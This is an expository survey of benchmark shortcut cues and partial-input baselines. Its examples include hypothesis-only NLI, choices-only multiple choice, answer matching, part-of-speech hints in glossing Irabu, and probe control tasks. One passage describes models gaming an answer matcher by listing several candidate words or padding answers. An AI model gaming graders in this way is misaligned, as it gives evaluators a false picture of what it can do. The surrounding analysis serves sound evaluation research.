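Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten collections. They took a neural network that normally reads both sentences, removed the part that reads the premise, and trained the rest on each collection. It was more accurate than always guessing the most common label on six of the ten. The table shows six of the collections, including two on which the network did no better than that guess.

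| Collection | Most common label | Hypothesis only | Best reported result with both sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 69.0% | 89.3% |
| MNLI (development set) | 35.5% | 55.5% | 80.6% |
| SPR | 65.4% | 86.6% | 80.6% |
| FN+ | 57.5% | 61.1% | 80.5% |
| SICK | 56.9% | 56.9% | 84.6% |
| DPR | 50.0% | 50.0% | 49.5% |

On SNLI, the best model scored 55 points higher than always guessing the most common label, and a neural network that did not see the premise scored 35 points higher. The comparison is approximate because the last column comes from other, often more elaborate models with different training budgets. The network without the premise scored only two points higher on SNLI than the word-counting classifier of Gururangan and colleagues, which suggests that most of the signal is in individual words and short phrases.

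On SPR, the hypothesis-only model beat every published result. A program generated this collection from annotations about the participants in an event, with hypotheses such as "The judge was aware of the dismissing". A reader can often guess that a judge would be aware of a dismissal without reading about the case. Poliak and colleagues point out that such a guess may rest on knowledge of the world, which is arguably part of understanding language, or on statistical accidents of the collection, and the score alone does not show which.

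The DPR results show why the comparison should include the full-input score. The hypothesis-only model did no better than always guessing the most common label, but neither did the best published model, which used both sentences. Since models at the time could not do this task even with the premise, the low hypothesis-only score is weak evidence that the data are free of cues.

*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers could still infer labels from the hypotheses alone when language models wrote them instead of crowd workers. Classifiers trained on one language model's hypotheses worked much better on those of other language models than on SNLI, so different language models may produce similar wording patterns.

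### Answering without the story or without the question

In reading comprehension, a model answers a question about a passage. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, tested how well models do with only the question or only the passage. To make the question useless, they gave each passage the question from another item but kept the passage's own answer. To make the passage useless, they replaced it with random words and scattered the candidate answers among them. They kept the network and input format the same, so a change in the network's design could not cause a drop in the score.

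One of the data sets, the Children's Book Test, closely resembles the dictionary game. Each question gives twenty sentences from a story and a twenty-first with a word missing. The model picks the missing word from ten candidates, all the same part of speech. Knowing the part of speech therefore doesn't help, and matched random choice scores 10 per cent, the same as chance.

| Data | Model | Full input | Question only | Passage only |
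|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, nouns | Gated Attention Reader | 70.7% | 54.0% | 36.7% |
| Children's Book Test, verbs | memory network | 52.5% | 55.7% | 36.0% |
| Who-did-What (missing names) | Gated Attention Reader | 67.0% | 41.8% | 52.2% |
| CNN (missing names) | Gated Attention Reader | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% |
| SQuAD (F1) | QANet | 79.1% | 4.0% | 14.8% |

On verbs, the memory network did better without the story than with it. This shows a weakness in the network as well as in the data, because a model that used the story well would not do worse with it. On nouns, where the Gated Attention Reader was much stronger, the story added 17 points. Guessing a missing noun from its own sentence takes some knowledge of language, so it isn't a trick. But someone seeing the test's length would expect that a model must follow twenty sentences of a story, and a model can reach 54 per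 cent accuracy without doing so. Kaushik and Lipton also gave a memory network just the last of the twenty sentences, and its accuracy on verbs fell only from 48.8 to 45.0 per cent.

They judged CNN to be the most carefully designed of the fill-in-the-blank sets, since withholding either the passage or the question lowers the model's accuracy by at least 39 points. But a model that isn't given the question still reaches 38 per cent. A CNN passage mentions 26 people, places or organisations on average, so picking one at random would succeed only about 4 per cent of the time. The model probably does better than this because some names are much more likely than others to be the subject of a question.

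In SQuAD, the model answers by marking a stretch of the passage, so without the real passage it can answer almost nothing, even if the answers are predictable. The 4 per cent score confirms that a model needs the passage, but not that it has to understand it. A model could still match words in the question to nearby words in the passage, and neither partial-input baseline would detect that.

### Scoring the answers alone

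Large language models made it possible to build a similar baseline without any training. A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text, so researchers can use it to answer multiple-choice questions by picking the option with the highest probability after the question. For the answer-only baseline, they leave out the question and pick the option with the highest probability by itself.

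Li, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models*, did this with Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. They scored an answer of *n* tokens by its average log-probability,

score = (1/*n*) × Σ log P(token | question and earlier tokens of the answer),

and dropped the question from the formula for the baseline. The division by *n* keeps long answers from losing merely because they contain more tokens.

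| Benchmark | Chance | Answer only | With the question | Gain from the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (continue a description) | 25% | 57.0% | 79.1% | 22.1 points |
| PIQA (choose a way to do a household task) | 50% | 73.2% | 80.5% | 7.3 points |
| Winogrande (resolve a pronoun) | 50% | 50.8% | 71.1% | 20.3 points |
| Social IQa (explain people's behaviour) | 33% | 36.3% | 50.2% | 13.9 points |

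Gopher scores much further above chance on PIQA than on Winogrande, but most of its advantage on PIQA remains when the household task is left out of the input. On Winogrande, the answer-only baseline is at chance, so Gopher's 20-point advantage comes from using the sentence.

Between the smallest model tested, with 44 million parameters, and Gopher, accuracy on PIQA rose from 62.6 to 80.5 per cent, while the answer-only score rose from 60.2 to 73.2 per cent. About 13 of the 18 points gained by scaling up therefore also appear without the question. Li and colleagues recommend measuring common sense by the gap between the two scores, which grew from 2.4 to 7.3 points on PIQA and from 2.2 to 22.1 points on HellaSwag.

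The answer-only test gives a model only part of its input, and baselines of this kind can mislead. The risk is smaller here because the models were not fine-tuned on the benchmarks, and a sentence without a question before it is ordinary text to a language model. But without fine-tuning, the models also had no chance to learn the patterns of a particular benchmark, so their scores may understate how much of the task can be solved from the answers alone.

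### Showing a model only the options

Newer benchmarks usually list all the options in the prompt and ask for a letter. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, removed the question from such prompts. They tested four language models, the largest being LLaMA-2 with 70 billion parameters, on three benchmarks: HellaSwag, ARC (school science) and MMLU (exam questions from many subjects). Each prompt included 5 to 25 solved examples, also without questions, to show the model what to do. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model scored significantly higher than a rule that always picks the most common answer letter. The largest gain was 33 percentage points, for LLaMA-2 on HellaSwag, where it got 58.5 per cent right from the options alone.

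The models sometimes replied to these prompts with something other than one of the four letters. Balepur and colleagues scored each such reply as a random guess, worth 0.25, because the unusual prompt was the likely cause. Counting these replies as wrong did not change the conclusions.

The researchers then looked for explanations. To test whether the models had memorised the benchmark, they showed them the question with four blank options, or with the right answer repeated four times. Only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well, and none did notably well. They also tested whether the models favoured certain kinds of answer regardless of the alternatives, by showing one option at a time and asking whether it was correct. On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse this way than when they saw all the options together, which suggests that they also compared the options with each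 other. For instance, an even number stands out only when the other three options are odd.

HellaSwag had the strongest cues, probably because people wrote its correct endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones. The designer of the dictionary game made a similar mistake by taking the correct and wrong words from different lists.

### Fine-tuning on the options

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to pick the right option without seeing the question. They trained on a benchmark's own training set if it had one. Otherwise they trained on a random half of the test set and tested on the other half. The last column of the table shows the published scores corrected for chance.

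| Benchmark | Chance | Fine-tuned on options only | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions with images) | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 91% |

When Chandak and colleagues prompted Qwen3-4B with only the answer options from MMLU-Pro, it got 23 per cent right. After fine-tuning, it got 41 per cent right from the options alone. A researcher who only prompted the model would have missed more than half of the fine-tuned model's advantage over chance.

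MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, with extra wrong options written by GPT-4 Turbo to bring the number per question from four to ten. This lowered the chance baseline from 25 to 10 per cent, but the fine-tuned model's score from the choices alone rose slightly, probably because the added options read differently from the original ones and the model could rule many of them out.

GoldenSwag is a cleaned-up subset of HellaSwag. Its makers tested for shortcuts by prompting models without the question, and by that measure it was better than HellaSwag. Fine-tuning gave the opposite result, with models trained on the answer choices alone scoring 93 per cent on GoldenSwag and 87 per cent on HellaSwag. The cleaning apparently removed cues that models can use without fine-tuning but left many that they can learn to use through it.

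No ordinary model trains on half the test set, so some cues this method finds may be irrelevant in practice. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) responds that the method is meant to audit the data, not a model, and proposes that designers use it with cross-validation before releasing a benchmark. In the dictionary game, the designer would divide 200 test items into five groups of 40, fine-tune a hint-only model on four groups, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each group has been tested. Every item then has a prediction from a model that did not train on it, and the designer can replace the items that are too easy without the definition. The objection applies less when the designer is fine-tuning a model anyway, because the training and test items usually come from the same source and the model can learn the same regularities.

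### How far do the options drive a choice?

A choices-only score measures how many answers a model could get right without the question. In *Choices Speak Louder than Questions*, Cho, So and Lee (2025) instead examine how much the question contributes when it is present, by comparing a model's two highest-scoring options with and without the question.

Suppose the two leading candidates in the dictionary game are "orchard" and "lantern":

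| | "Orchard" | "Lantern" | Lead of "orchard" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability with the definition | −1.0 | −2.5 | 1.5 |
| Log-probability without the definition | −1.2 | −2.4 | 1.2 |

The options alone give "orchard" a lead of 1.2, and the definition adds 0.3, for a total of 1.5. Cho and colleagues call a decision choice-sensitive if the options contribute more to the lead than the question does, as they do here.

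Across three model families and the three benchmarks that Balepur and colleagues used, 20 to 40 per cent of decisions were choice-sensitive when the prompt listed the options. The share was 50 to 60 per cent when the prompt left the options out and the model scored each one as a continuation of the question. In this second format, larger models were less choice-sensitive, as were models with additional training in following instructions, with one exception.

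The term "choice-sensitive" can suggest more than the measure shows. The choice of "orchard" above counts as choice-sensitive even though it is correct and the definition points towards it. The calculation also depends on a prompt with an empty question, which may give odd probabilities. Cho and colleagues propose a score based on how much the question raises each option's probability, adjusted for how much it could have risen. In their experiments, this score remained stable when they altered the options, but the usual scores did not.

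### Flagging single items with BenchMarker

Balepur and colleagues also found that a model can sometimes work out the missing question from the options. Given a list of foods and a list of nutrients, for instance, it may guess the likely question. Whether that counts as a shortcut is disputed, but it clearly differs from picking the longest option.

Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, use this distinction to flag individual items. Their tool first shows the options to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet and takes a majority vote on the answer. The models also reason step by step and guess the original question. Another language model then judges whether the guessed question means the same as the real one. The tool reports a shortcut only if the models found the right answer and the guessed question does not match. (It also looks for items that appear online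 and for badly written ones.)

On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the models answered 83 per cent of the items from the options alone, but because of the extra condition the tool flagged only 6 per cent. It flagged 12 per cent of the items on MMLU, 23 per cent on Social IQa and 31 per cent on HellaSwag.

To check the judge, GPT-5, a researcher compared the guessed and real questions for 271 items. GPT-5 agreed with the researcher on 82 per cent, compared with 64 per cent for always answering "no shortcut". Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance in the same way as the chance-corrected score, was 0.61. That is decent agreement, but the judge was still wrong on nearly one item in five, so flagged items still need checking. The check also covered only the comparison of questions. A mismatch shows that the model did not recover the question, but concluding that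 it used a superficial cue requires a further assumption.

The ten models that Balepur and colleagues tested had an average accuracy of 77 per cent on both flagged and unflagged items, pooled over twelve benchmarks. Removing the flagged items did not change the models' ranking. The flagged items may have been harder in other respects, which could have hidden any advantage they gave the models.

BenchMarker flags 12 per cent of items in both MMLU and MMLU-Pro, whereas Chandak and colleagues, using a fine-tuned model, found much stronger cues in MMLU-Pro than in MMLU. These results are compatible because BenchMarker prompts models that were not trained on the benchmark's options, so it can miss patterns that appear only across many items. A designer who fine-tunes a model needs a baseline trained on the options alone, and can then use a tool like BenchMarker to find suspicious items.

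### Removing the options altogether

If the options give away the answer, a test designer can leave them out. In answer matching, the model under test is given only the question and writes its own answer. A second language model, the matcher, is given the question and checks whether this answer means the same as the reference answer. The matcher doesn't need to solve the problem, so its task is easier than judging an answer without a reference.

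Chandak and colleagues tested the method on difficult mathematics problems whose answers a program can check reliably. They measured agreement with the program using Scott's π, another measure corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Way of grading | Agreement with the program (π) |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge, without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters) as matcher | 0.97 |
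| DeepSeek-V3 as matcher | 0.98 |

A small matcher with the reference answer did far better than a very large judge without it. In 85 per cent of the cases where multiple choice disagreed with the program, the model had picked the right option but failed to produce the right answer by itself. Part of this gap is expected, because recognising an answer and producing one are different tasks. The low figure for multiple choice shows that it is a poor substitute for a test of producing answers, though it may still measure recognition well.

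Answer matching also worked for answers in words. On questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the best matchers agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. Compared with multiple choice, some models changed places in the ranking, and accuracy on GPQA-Diamond fell by more than 20 per cent. Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote longer replies when they were given options.

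Many questions have more than one defensible answer when their options are removed. For example, a player who reads only "a piece of land planted with fruit trees" might reasonably answer "grove". Chandak and colleagues kept only questions that were specific enough and had a single right answer. This removed more than half of the questions and left a larger share about science and mathematics. A designer could instead write more precise definitions or list every acceptable word. Even a long list would not be enough for tasks such as translation or summarising, which have a great many good answers.

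A model could also try to exploit the matcher, for example by naming several words so that one might count, which is the free-text version of returning every candidate. Chandak and colleagues did not test for this. They suggest also reporting multiple-choice scores, so that readers can be suspicious of a model that does well only with a matcher. *Gaming the Answer Matcher* (2026) studies similar manipulations, including padded answers and answers that start correctly and then contradict themselves.

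Answer matching removes only the cues in the options. In the smaller dictionary game with unequal frequencies, a fine-tuned model could still score 52 per cent by giving the most frequent answer for each hint, even if its input included neither the definition nor the candidates.

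## What does a part-of-speech hint give away?

In the dictionary game with equal frequencies, the part-of-speech hint raises a guesser's expected score from 10 to 40 per cent. Another measure of its value is the bit, the amount of information that halves the number of equally likely answers. Identifying one word among ten takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Once the player has the hint, a noun still takes 2 bits, a verb 1.6, an adjective 1 and the adverb none. Weighting these by how often each hint appears gives

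0.4 × 2 + 0.3 × 1.6 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 ≈ 1.5 bits.

The hint therefore supplies about 1.8 of the 3.3 bits the player needs, or more than half. If the player had to find the word in a dictionary of 36,000 entries with the same mix of word classes, the hint would still supply 1.8 bits, but the player would need about 15. The same tag gives away a much larger share of the answer when there are few candidates.

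### When a tag settles the meaning of a word

In word-sense disambiguation, the candidates are the dictionary meanings of a single word, so the list is usually very short. A simplified entry for "bank" might have three meanings: a financial institution (noun), the side of a river (noun), and to tilt an aircraft (verb). In "the pilot banked to the left", the tag "verb" leaves only one meaning, so a model can get the item right without reading the sentence. In "they walked along the bank", the tag "noun" leaves two. A random choice between them is right half the time, and a model needs the rest of the sentence to tell which one is meant.

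In *The Grammar of Sense*, Wilks and Stevenson counted how often each situation arises in the Longman Dictionary of Contemporary English, which groups closely related meanings of a word into homographs. In this dictionary, 12 per cent of words have more than one homograph. For 88 per cent of those words, a correct tag always identifies the homograph. For another 7 per cent, some tags do and others don't, as with "bank" above. For the remaining 5 per cent, no tag identifies the homograph.

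They then tried this on five newspaper articles totalling about 1,700 words. A program tagged each word, discarded the homographs whose part of speech didn't match the tag, and took the first one left, which is normally the most frequent. It chose the correct homograph for 92 per cent of the content words (nouns, verbs and the like). But 43 per cent of these words had only one homograph, so the program could not get them wrong. It chose correctly for 87.4 per cent of the others. The program used frequency as well as the tag, and Wilks and Stevenson give no score for frequency alone on these articles, so the tag's own contribution is unclear.

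Homographs are also a coarse target. As *Word Sense Disambiguation using Optimised Combinations of Knowledge Sources* points out, all the meanings within a homograph share a part of speech, so a tag cannot distinguish them. *Sense Tagging* describes a program that combined several sources of information. On a small test set, it found the right homograph for 86 per cent of the words with more than one homograph, but the right individual meaning for only 57 per cent of words.

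Recent tests ask language models to identify individual meanings. *Do Large Language Models Understand Word Senses?* (Meconi, Stirpe and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which someone hears parts of a building cracking overhead. The model must decide whether "building" means a structure with a roof and walls, the act of constructing something, the construction business, or the occupants of a building. All four meanings are nouns, so the tag "noun" doesn't rule any of them out. A tag also wouldn't have helped with the three GPT-4o mistakes that the paper prints as examples. In one, a stranger "started to cross the street", and GPT-4o chose the meaning of "start" that describes a sudden movement of surprise, which is a verb, as is the right meaning.

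### When the definition already contains the hint

The dictionary game goes in the opposite direction, from a definition to a word. A system that does this is called a reverse dictionary. Zhang, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-channel Reverse Dictionary Model*, note that a definition usually reveals the part of speech of the word it describes. Their design uses this by predicting the word class from the definition and raising the score of every word in that class:

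score of a word = *a* × (fit with the definition) + *b* × (support for its word class) + similar terms for its parts, category and elements of meaning,

where *a* and *b* are weights. On definitions absent from training, the full model typically ranked the right word 54th in its vocabulary, compared with 101st for a version without the extra terms. The English results do not show how much of this improvement comes from the word class.

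The definitions in the dictionary game also reveal the part of speech. "A piece of land planted with fruit trees" can only describe a noun, while a definition of "borrow" would probably begin with "to take". The hint "noun" therefore adds almost nothing for a model that reads the definition, but it is very useful to a model that doesn't.

Deleting the hint also does not remove all the information it gives. A fine-tuned model could learn that definitions beginning with "a" belong to nouns and those beginning with "to" belong to verbs, and ignore everything after the first word. If first words identified the class perfectly, this rule would score 40 per cent, the same as matched random choice with the hint. Removing the tag therefore does not necessarily lower the baseline to 10 per cent.

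### Glossing Irabu with and without tags

Interlinear glossing shows how much a model can gain from part-of-speech tags. In this task, a linguist divides a sentence into its smallest meaningful units and writes a label under each one, such as "father", "past tense" or "subject". In *A POS Tier Is the Key to Automated Annotation*, Shimoji (2026) studied whether the tags help software do this for Irabu, an endangered language spoken on a small Japanese island. The study used just under an hour of stories and conversation, which Shimoji had recorded and labelled by hand.

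Shimoji trained small neural networks from scratch because so little Irabu text exists. Each network received a sentence as a sequence of units and predicted the grammatical labels. One version also received a tag for each unit, from a set of 32. The two versions were otherwise identical and had the same training data, so any difference in their scores comes from the tags. The test covered 405 grammatical units, and the scores are averages over five training runs.

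| Tags in the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Checked by hand | 93.7% |
| Predicted by a tagger | 89.7% |
| None | 89.3% |

Hand-checked tags raised accuracy by 4.35 points, removing about two fifths of the errors. The gain was statistically significant in all five runs.

Much of the gain came from small words whose form does not reveal their function. The particle "ga" occurs 112 times in the recordings and has six grammatical labels. Shimoji found that the tag of "ga" and the class of the next word nearly always determine the right label.

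| Tag of "ga" | Next word | Label | Cases that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus particle | any | focus (emphasis) | 28 of 28 |
| Sentence-final particle | any | question | 10 of 10 |
| Verb ending | any | purpose | 11 of 11 |
| Case particle | verb | subject | 11 of 11 |
| Case particle | noun | possession | 27 of 35 |
| Case particle | anything else | subject | 13 of 16 |

As with "bank", only some tags determine the answer. If "ga" is tagged as a focus particle, the model doesn't need the rest of the sentence. If it is tagged as a case particle, it can mark possession, as in "father's boat", or the subject, as in "who took it", so the model has to use the next word to tell which.

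In the test, the network with hand-checked tags labelled all 10 instances of grammatical "ga" correctly, and the network without tags got 7 right. For example, the network without tags mistook the "ga" in "father's boat" for a subject marker. With so few instances, this difference could be chance. If the two networks were equally good, three disagreements would all favour the same network a quarter of the time. The evidence that tags help therefore comes mainly from the full set of 405 units.

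Tags helped more when the networks had less training data. With about 12 minutes of recordings, tags added 11.6 points, and a network trained with tags on 23 minutes did as well as one trained without them on 47.

### Why predicted tags barely helped

All these gains depend on a person supplying correct tags. When Shimoji used a second network to predict the tags, the gain shrank to 0.40 points, less than its variation between training runs. The tagger mislabeled 34 of the 405 units, and these errors cancelled almost all of the benefit.

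| | Hand-checked tags | Predicted tags | No tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 371 units with a correct prediction | 96.3% | 96.0% | 93.0% |
| 34 units with a wrong prediction | 65.3% | 21.8% | 49.4% |

Correct predictions added 3.0 points on 91.6 per cent of the units, and wrong ones cost 27.6 points on the other 8.4 per cent:

0.916 × 3.0 − 0.084 × 27.6 ≈ 0.4 points.

The 34 units were hard even without tags, since the network that had none got only half of them right. But wrong tags led to much worse results on the same units than no tags, probably because the network had trained only on correct tags and so hadn't learned when to ignore them. The tagger's mistakes served as an unplanned test of false hints, and they confirm that the network relied on the tags.

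Shimoji also replaced some of the hand-checked tags with wrong ones, copying the tagger's typical confusions. The gain was 3.2 points with 4 per cent of tags wrong and 1.6 points with 8 per cent wrong, and it disappeared at about 14 per cent. The real tagger was wrong on 12 per cent of all units, but it helped less than this simulation would predict because its mistakes were concentrated on the difficult units.

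### A help to the linguist, a confound for the claim

The network's reliance on tags is useful to a linguist. Someone who has just divided a sentence into units usually knows their word classes already and can choose from 32 tags quickly. If the linguist checks the tags before the network predicts the labels, fewer labels need correcting. Shimoji recommends this procedure, which helps whether or not the network understands anything.

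The hint would matter if someone cited the 93.7 per cent as evidence that the network understands Irabu sentences. To tag "ga" as a focus particle, an annotator must work out what it does in the sentence. The tag gives the network the result, so part of the score reflects the annotator's work. The table's rules for "ga" use no word meanings, yet they give the right label in 100 of its 112 occurrences. (Shimoji found the rules in the same recordings, so they would probably do slightly worse on new ones.) Ten right answers out of ten are therefore weak evidence that the network has learned anything beyond these rules.

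Using word class and word order to tell a possessor from a subject can fairly be called knowing grammar, but it does not support a claim that the network understands what a sentence is about. The relevant score for what the software can do by itself is the 89.7 per cent with predicted tags, because no person supplied those word classes.

### Do language models use word class when nobody supplies it?

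The Irabu network could hardly have avoided using the tags, because they were a separate part of its input and highly predictive. A model that has to infer word class from the sentence may not use it. *Context and POS in Action* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared people and language models on 64 Chinese homonyms, words with two unrelated meanings. For half of them, both meanings had the same word class, as with *fěnsī*, which can mean "vermicelli" or "fans", both nouns. The other half could be a noun or a verb, such as *fēnghuà*, which can refer to public morals or to the weathering of rock. Chinese words do not change form with their class, so a reader has to infer it from the sentence.

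The participants read 512 pairs of sentences and rated from 1 to 7 how similar the homonym's meaning was in each pair. The researchers gave nearly the same instructions to Llama and Qwen models that they had not fine-tuned. They counted an answer as correct if the model gave more total probability to the ratings on the correct side of the scale. People were right 86.9 per cent of the time and the best model, Qwen3-8B-Base, 68.9 per cent. Only a few models did better than chance. The human score is somewhat inflated because Xie and colleagues excluded participants with an accuracy below 70 per cent, a rule that would also have excluded the best model.

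Xie and colleagues conclude that only people used part of speech, and suggest that this may explain why people were more accurate. They base the conclusion on response times. When the two meanings differed but the sentences were similar, people took longer if the meanings also belonged to different parts of speech. This shows that part of speech affected how people processed the sentences, but not that it made them more accurate.

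The researchers measured how much probability the models gave to the correct ratings and found no comparable effect, although word class had a weak statistical influence on Qwen3-8B-Base in some conditions. The test was also less sensitive than the one with people, with at most 512 values per model compared with more than 20,000 timed responses. The models were small, and several gave nearly the same rating to every pair, so the result may not hold for stronger models. It still illustrates that an input can contain a useful cue that doesn't measurably affect a model's answers.

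### The same problem inside the model

Some researchers look for part-of-speech information in a model's internal states, the lists of numbers it computes for each word. They train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a word's tag from these numbers. If the probe succeeds, they infer that the model has encoded the word's class. But the probe may be relying on a shortcut. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of "walk", which a probe could learn to recognise and label a verb without any information about its role in the sentence.

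Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this. They gave each distinct word a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word occurred, so "orchard" might be a verb in every sentence. A language model would not have learned these invented tags, so a probe should only be able to predict them by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They drew the random tags in roughly the same proportions as the real ones, so that guessing would be about equally successful on both tasks. They call the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random tags its selectivity.

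They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, using 45 tags.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (a weighted sum for each tag) | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 points |

All three predict the real tags almost equally well, but the large network also learns meaningless ones very well. Its 97.3 per cent is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's 97.2 per cent. The large network had the capacity to memorise the real tags, but it may not have done so.

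Measuring selectivity as well as accuracy can also change which layer of a model looks most informative. Linear probes were slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6 against 97.2 per cent) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0 points). Hewitt and Liang suggest that each word's identity is easier to read from the first layer, which makes memorising easier.

Random labels are an imperfect control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they create a task unlike real language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is pure memorisation, unlike in the real task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether the control score measures only the probe. In its experiments, accuracy on the random tags fell substantially when a randomly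 initialised language model replaced the trained one. How easily a probe memorises the tags therefore also depends on the model's internal states, so two models' selectivity scores can differ for reasons unrelated to grammar.

### Repeated words in edge-probing data

Another common control is to apply the same probe to a network of the same design with random weights. Probes on this untrained network often score nearly as well as probes on a trained model. Critics took this as a sign that the probes were learning the task by themselves.

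Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, traced much of the problem to the data. In edge probing tests, a probe uses the model's internal states to label a word or phrase, or the relation between two of them. The researchers examined 17 data sets and found that many test items also occurred in the training data, including 98 per cent of those in one part-of-speech collection. Most of the words in the new test sentences had already appeared in training, so testing on unseen sentences did not rule out memorisation. Even an untrained network produces similar numbers each time it processes the same word, so a probe can learn to identify the word from those numbers and give the tag it had in training.

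Ray Choudhury and Kalra then removed the items that a probe could have memorised. On that part-of-speech collection, the accuracy of a linear probe fell by about 15 per cent with BERT and by 72 per cent with the untrained version. Some drop is unsurprising, because the remaining words are rare and probably harder to tag. But the items were the same for both networks, so the large difference between them is evidence that BERT encodes information about word class. Several other tasks, including name recognition, showed a similar pattern. But when the task was to decide whether two words are grammatically connected, removing repeated items affected both networks about equally.

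### A probe of Llama-3-8B

In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) ran a random-label control on a more recent model, Llama-3-8B. Before probing the model's internal states, they passed them through a sparse autoencoder, a second network that turns each state into a very long list of numbers, nearly all zero. The hope is that each number stands for something recognisable. A probe on these lists predicted the part of speech with an accuracy of 0.88. When each distinct word had a random tag instead, accuracy was 0.54.

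Bondielli and colleagues conclude from the 34-point gap that memorising words plays only a minor role, but another of their results complicates this. They trained a probe on the model's embedding layer, which assigns each word piece a fixed list of numbers before the model processes the surrounding sentence. That probe also reached 0.88. It could not tell the noun "love" from the verb, so it must have relied on which class each word usually belongs to.

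The two results are compatible if the embeddings of nouns resemble one another, and those of verbs do too. A probe can then learn the real classes from these similarities, whereas it would have to memorise random tags word by word. The control therefore shows that the probe does more than memorise arbitrary pairs of words and tags, but not that it uses information about a word's role in its sentence. A probe applied directly to a late layer of Llama-3-8B scored 0.92, four points higher, and some of that difference may come from context.

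Probing the fine-tuned model in the dictionary game would have a simpler confound. The input already contains the tag "noun", so a probe could succeed merely because the model's internal states still contain a copy of the tag. Even with the hint removed, success would show only that the word class can be recovered from those states. Bondielli and colleagues say of their own probe that showing the model uses the information would require changing the internal states and observing the effect on its output.

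## What happens when the hint is changed or the task made harder?

Models that work in different ways can all score 55 per cent in the dictionary game. To tell them apart, the designer can delete the hints, shuffle them between items, or replace each one with a false hint, such as "verb" for "orchard", and see how the score changes.

The table gives the expected scores of four made-up models in the game with four nouns, three verbs, two adjectives and one adverb, where each of the ten words is the right answer equally often. A model "knows" a definition if it can pick the right word from the definition alone.

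| Model | True hints | No hints | Shuffled hints | False hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores definitions and guesses among the words that fit the hint | 40% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Knows 25% of the definitions and guesses the rest from the hint | 55% | 32.5% | 32.5% | 25% |
| Rules out words that don't fit the hint, then does the same | 55% | 32.5% | 15% | 0% |
| Knows 50% of the definitions, ignores the hint and guesses the rest | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% |

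Shuffling the hints leaves 30 per cent of items with the right part of speech by chance (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1²). Guessing among the words that fit a shuffled hint gives the right answer 10 per cent of the time, the same as guessing without a hint.

The last model's score never changes, so it does not use the hint. The second and third models have learned exactly the same definitions, but false hints lower one's score to 25 per cent and the other's to zero. A score of zero with false hints therefore shows that a model follows the hint, but gives little evidence of whether it can match definitions.

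### Why deleting the hint gives an ambiguous result

The table assumes that the change in prompt format from removing the hint doesn't affect any model's score. But a real fine-tuned model was trained only on prompts that included a part of speech, so deleting it can lower the score just by making the format unfamiliar, as deleting the definition can.

One check is to delete something useless, such as an item number that appeared in every training prompt. If that also lowers the score, the format matters. A better solution is to write "unknown" instead of the hint in, say, a fifth of the training items. The model then learns what to do without a hint, and the designer can test the same model with and without one.

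Shuffled and false hints keep the format but produce combinations that never occurred in training, such as a definition of "orchard" marked "verb". Some of the drop in performance may come from the contradiction between the hint and the definition.

Retraining without hints, as Shimoji did with the Irabu tags, avoids testing a model on unfamiliar inputs, but it produces a different model. If the new model scores 50 per cent, the designer learns that the training procedure works nearly as well without hints, which helps in deciding whether to include them. The original model may still depend on the hint for most of its answers, because it could learn an easier rule from the hint.

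### Removing a cue or replacing it

Matton and colleagues measured the difference between removing a cue and replacing it. They fine-tuned six language models to judge whether a solution to a mathematics problem was correct. At the end of each solution, they added a statement that the writer thought it was correct, thought it was incorrect, or was unsure. This statement strongly predicted the label in training, and they reversed the relation in the test. In a second task, the models had to tell attorneys from paralegals by their biographies, with gender as the cue.

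The scores below are AUROC values. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the model tends to rank the examples in the wrong order.

| Test input | Mathematics | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed cue left in place | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| Cue removed | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Average over all values of the cue | 0.70 | 0.91 |
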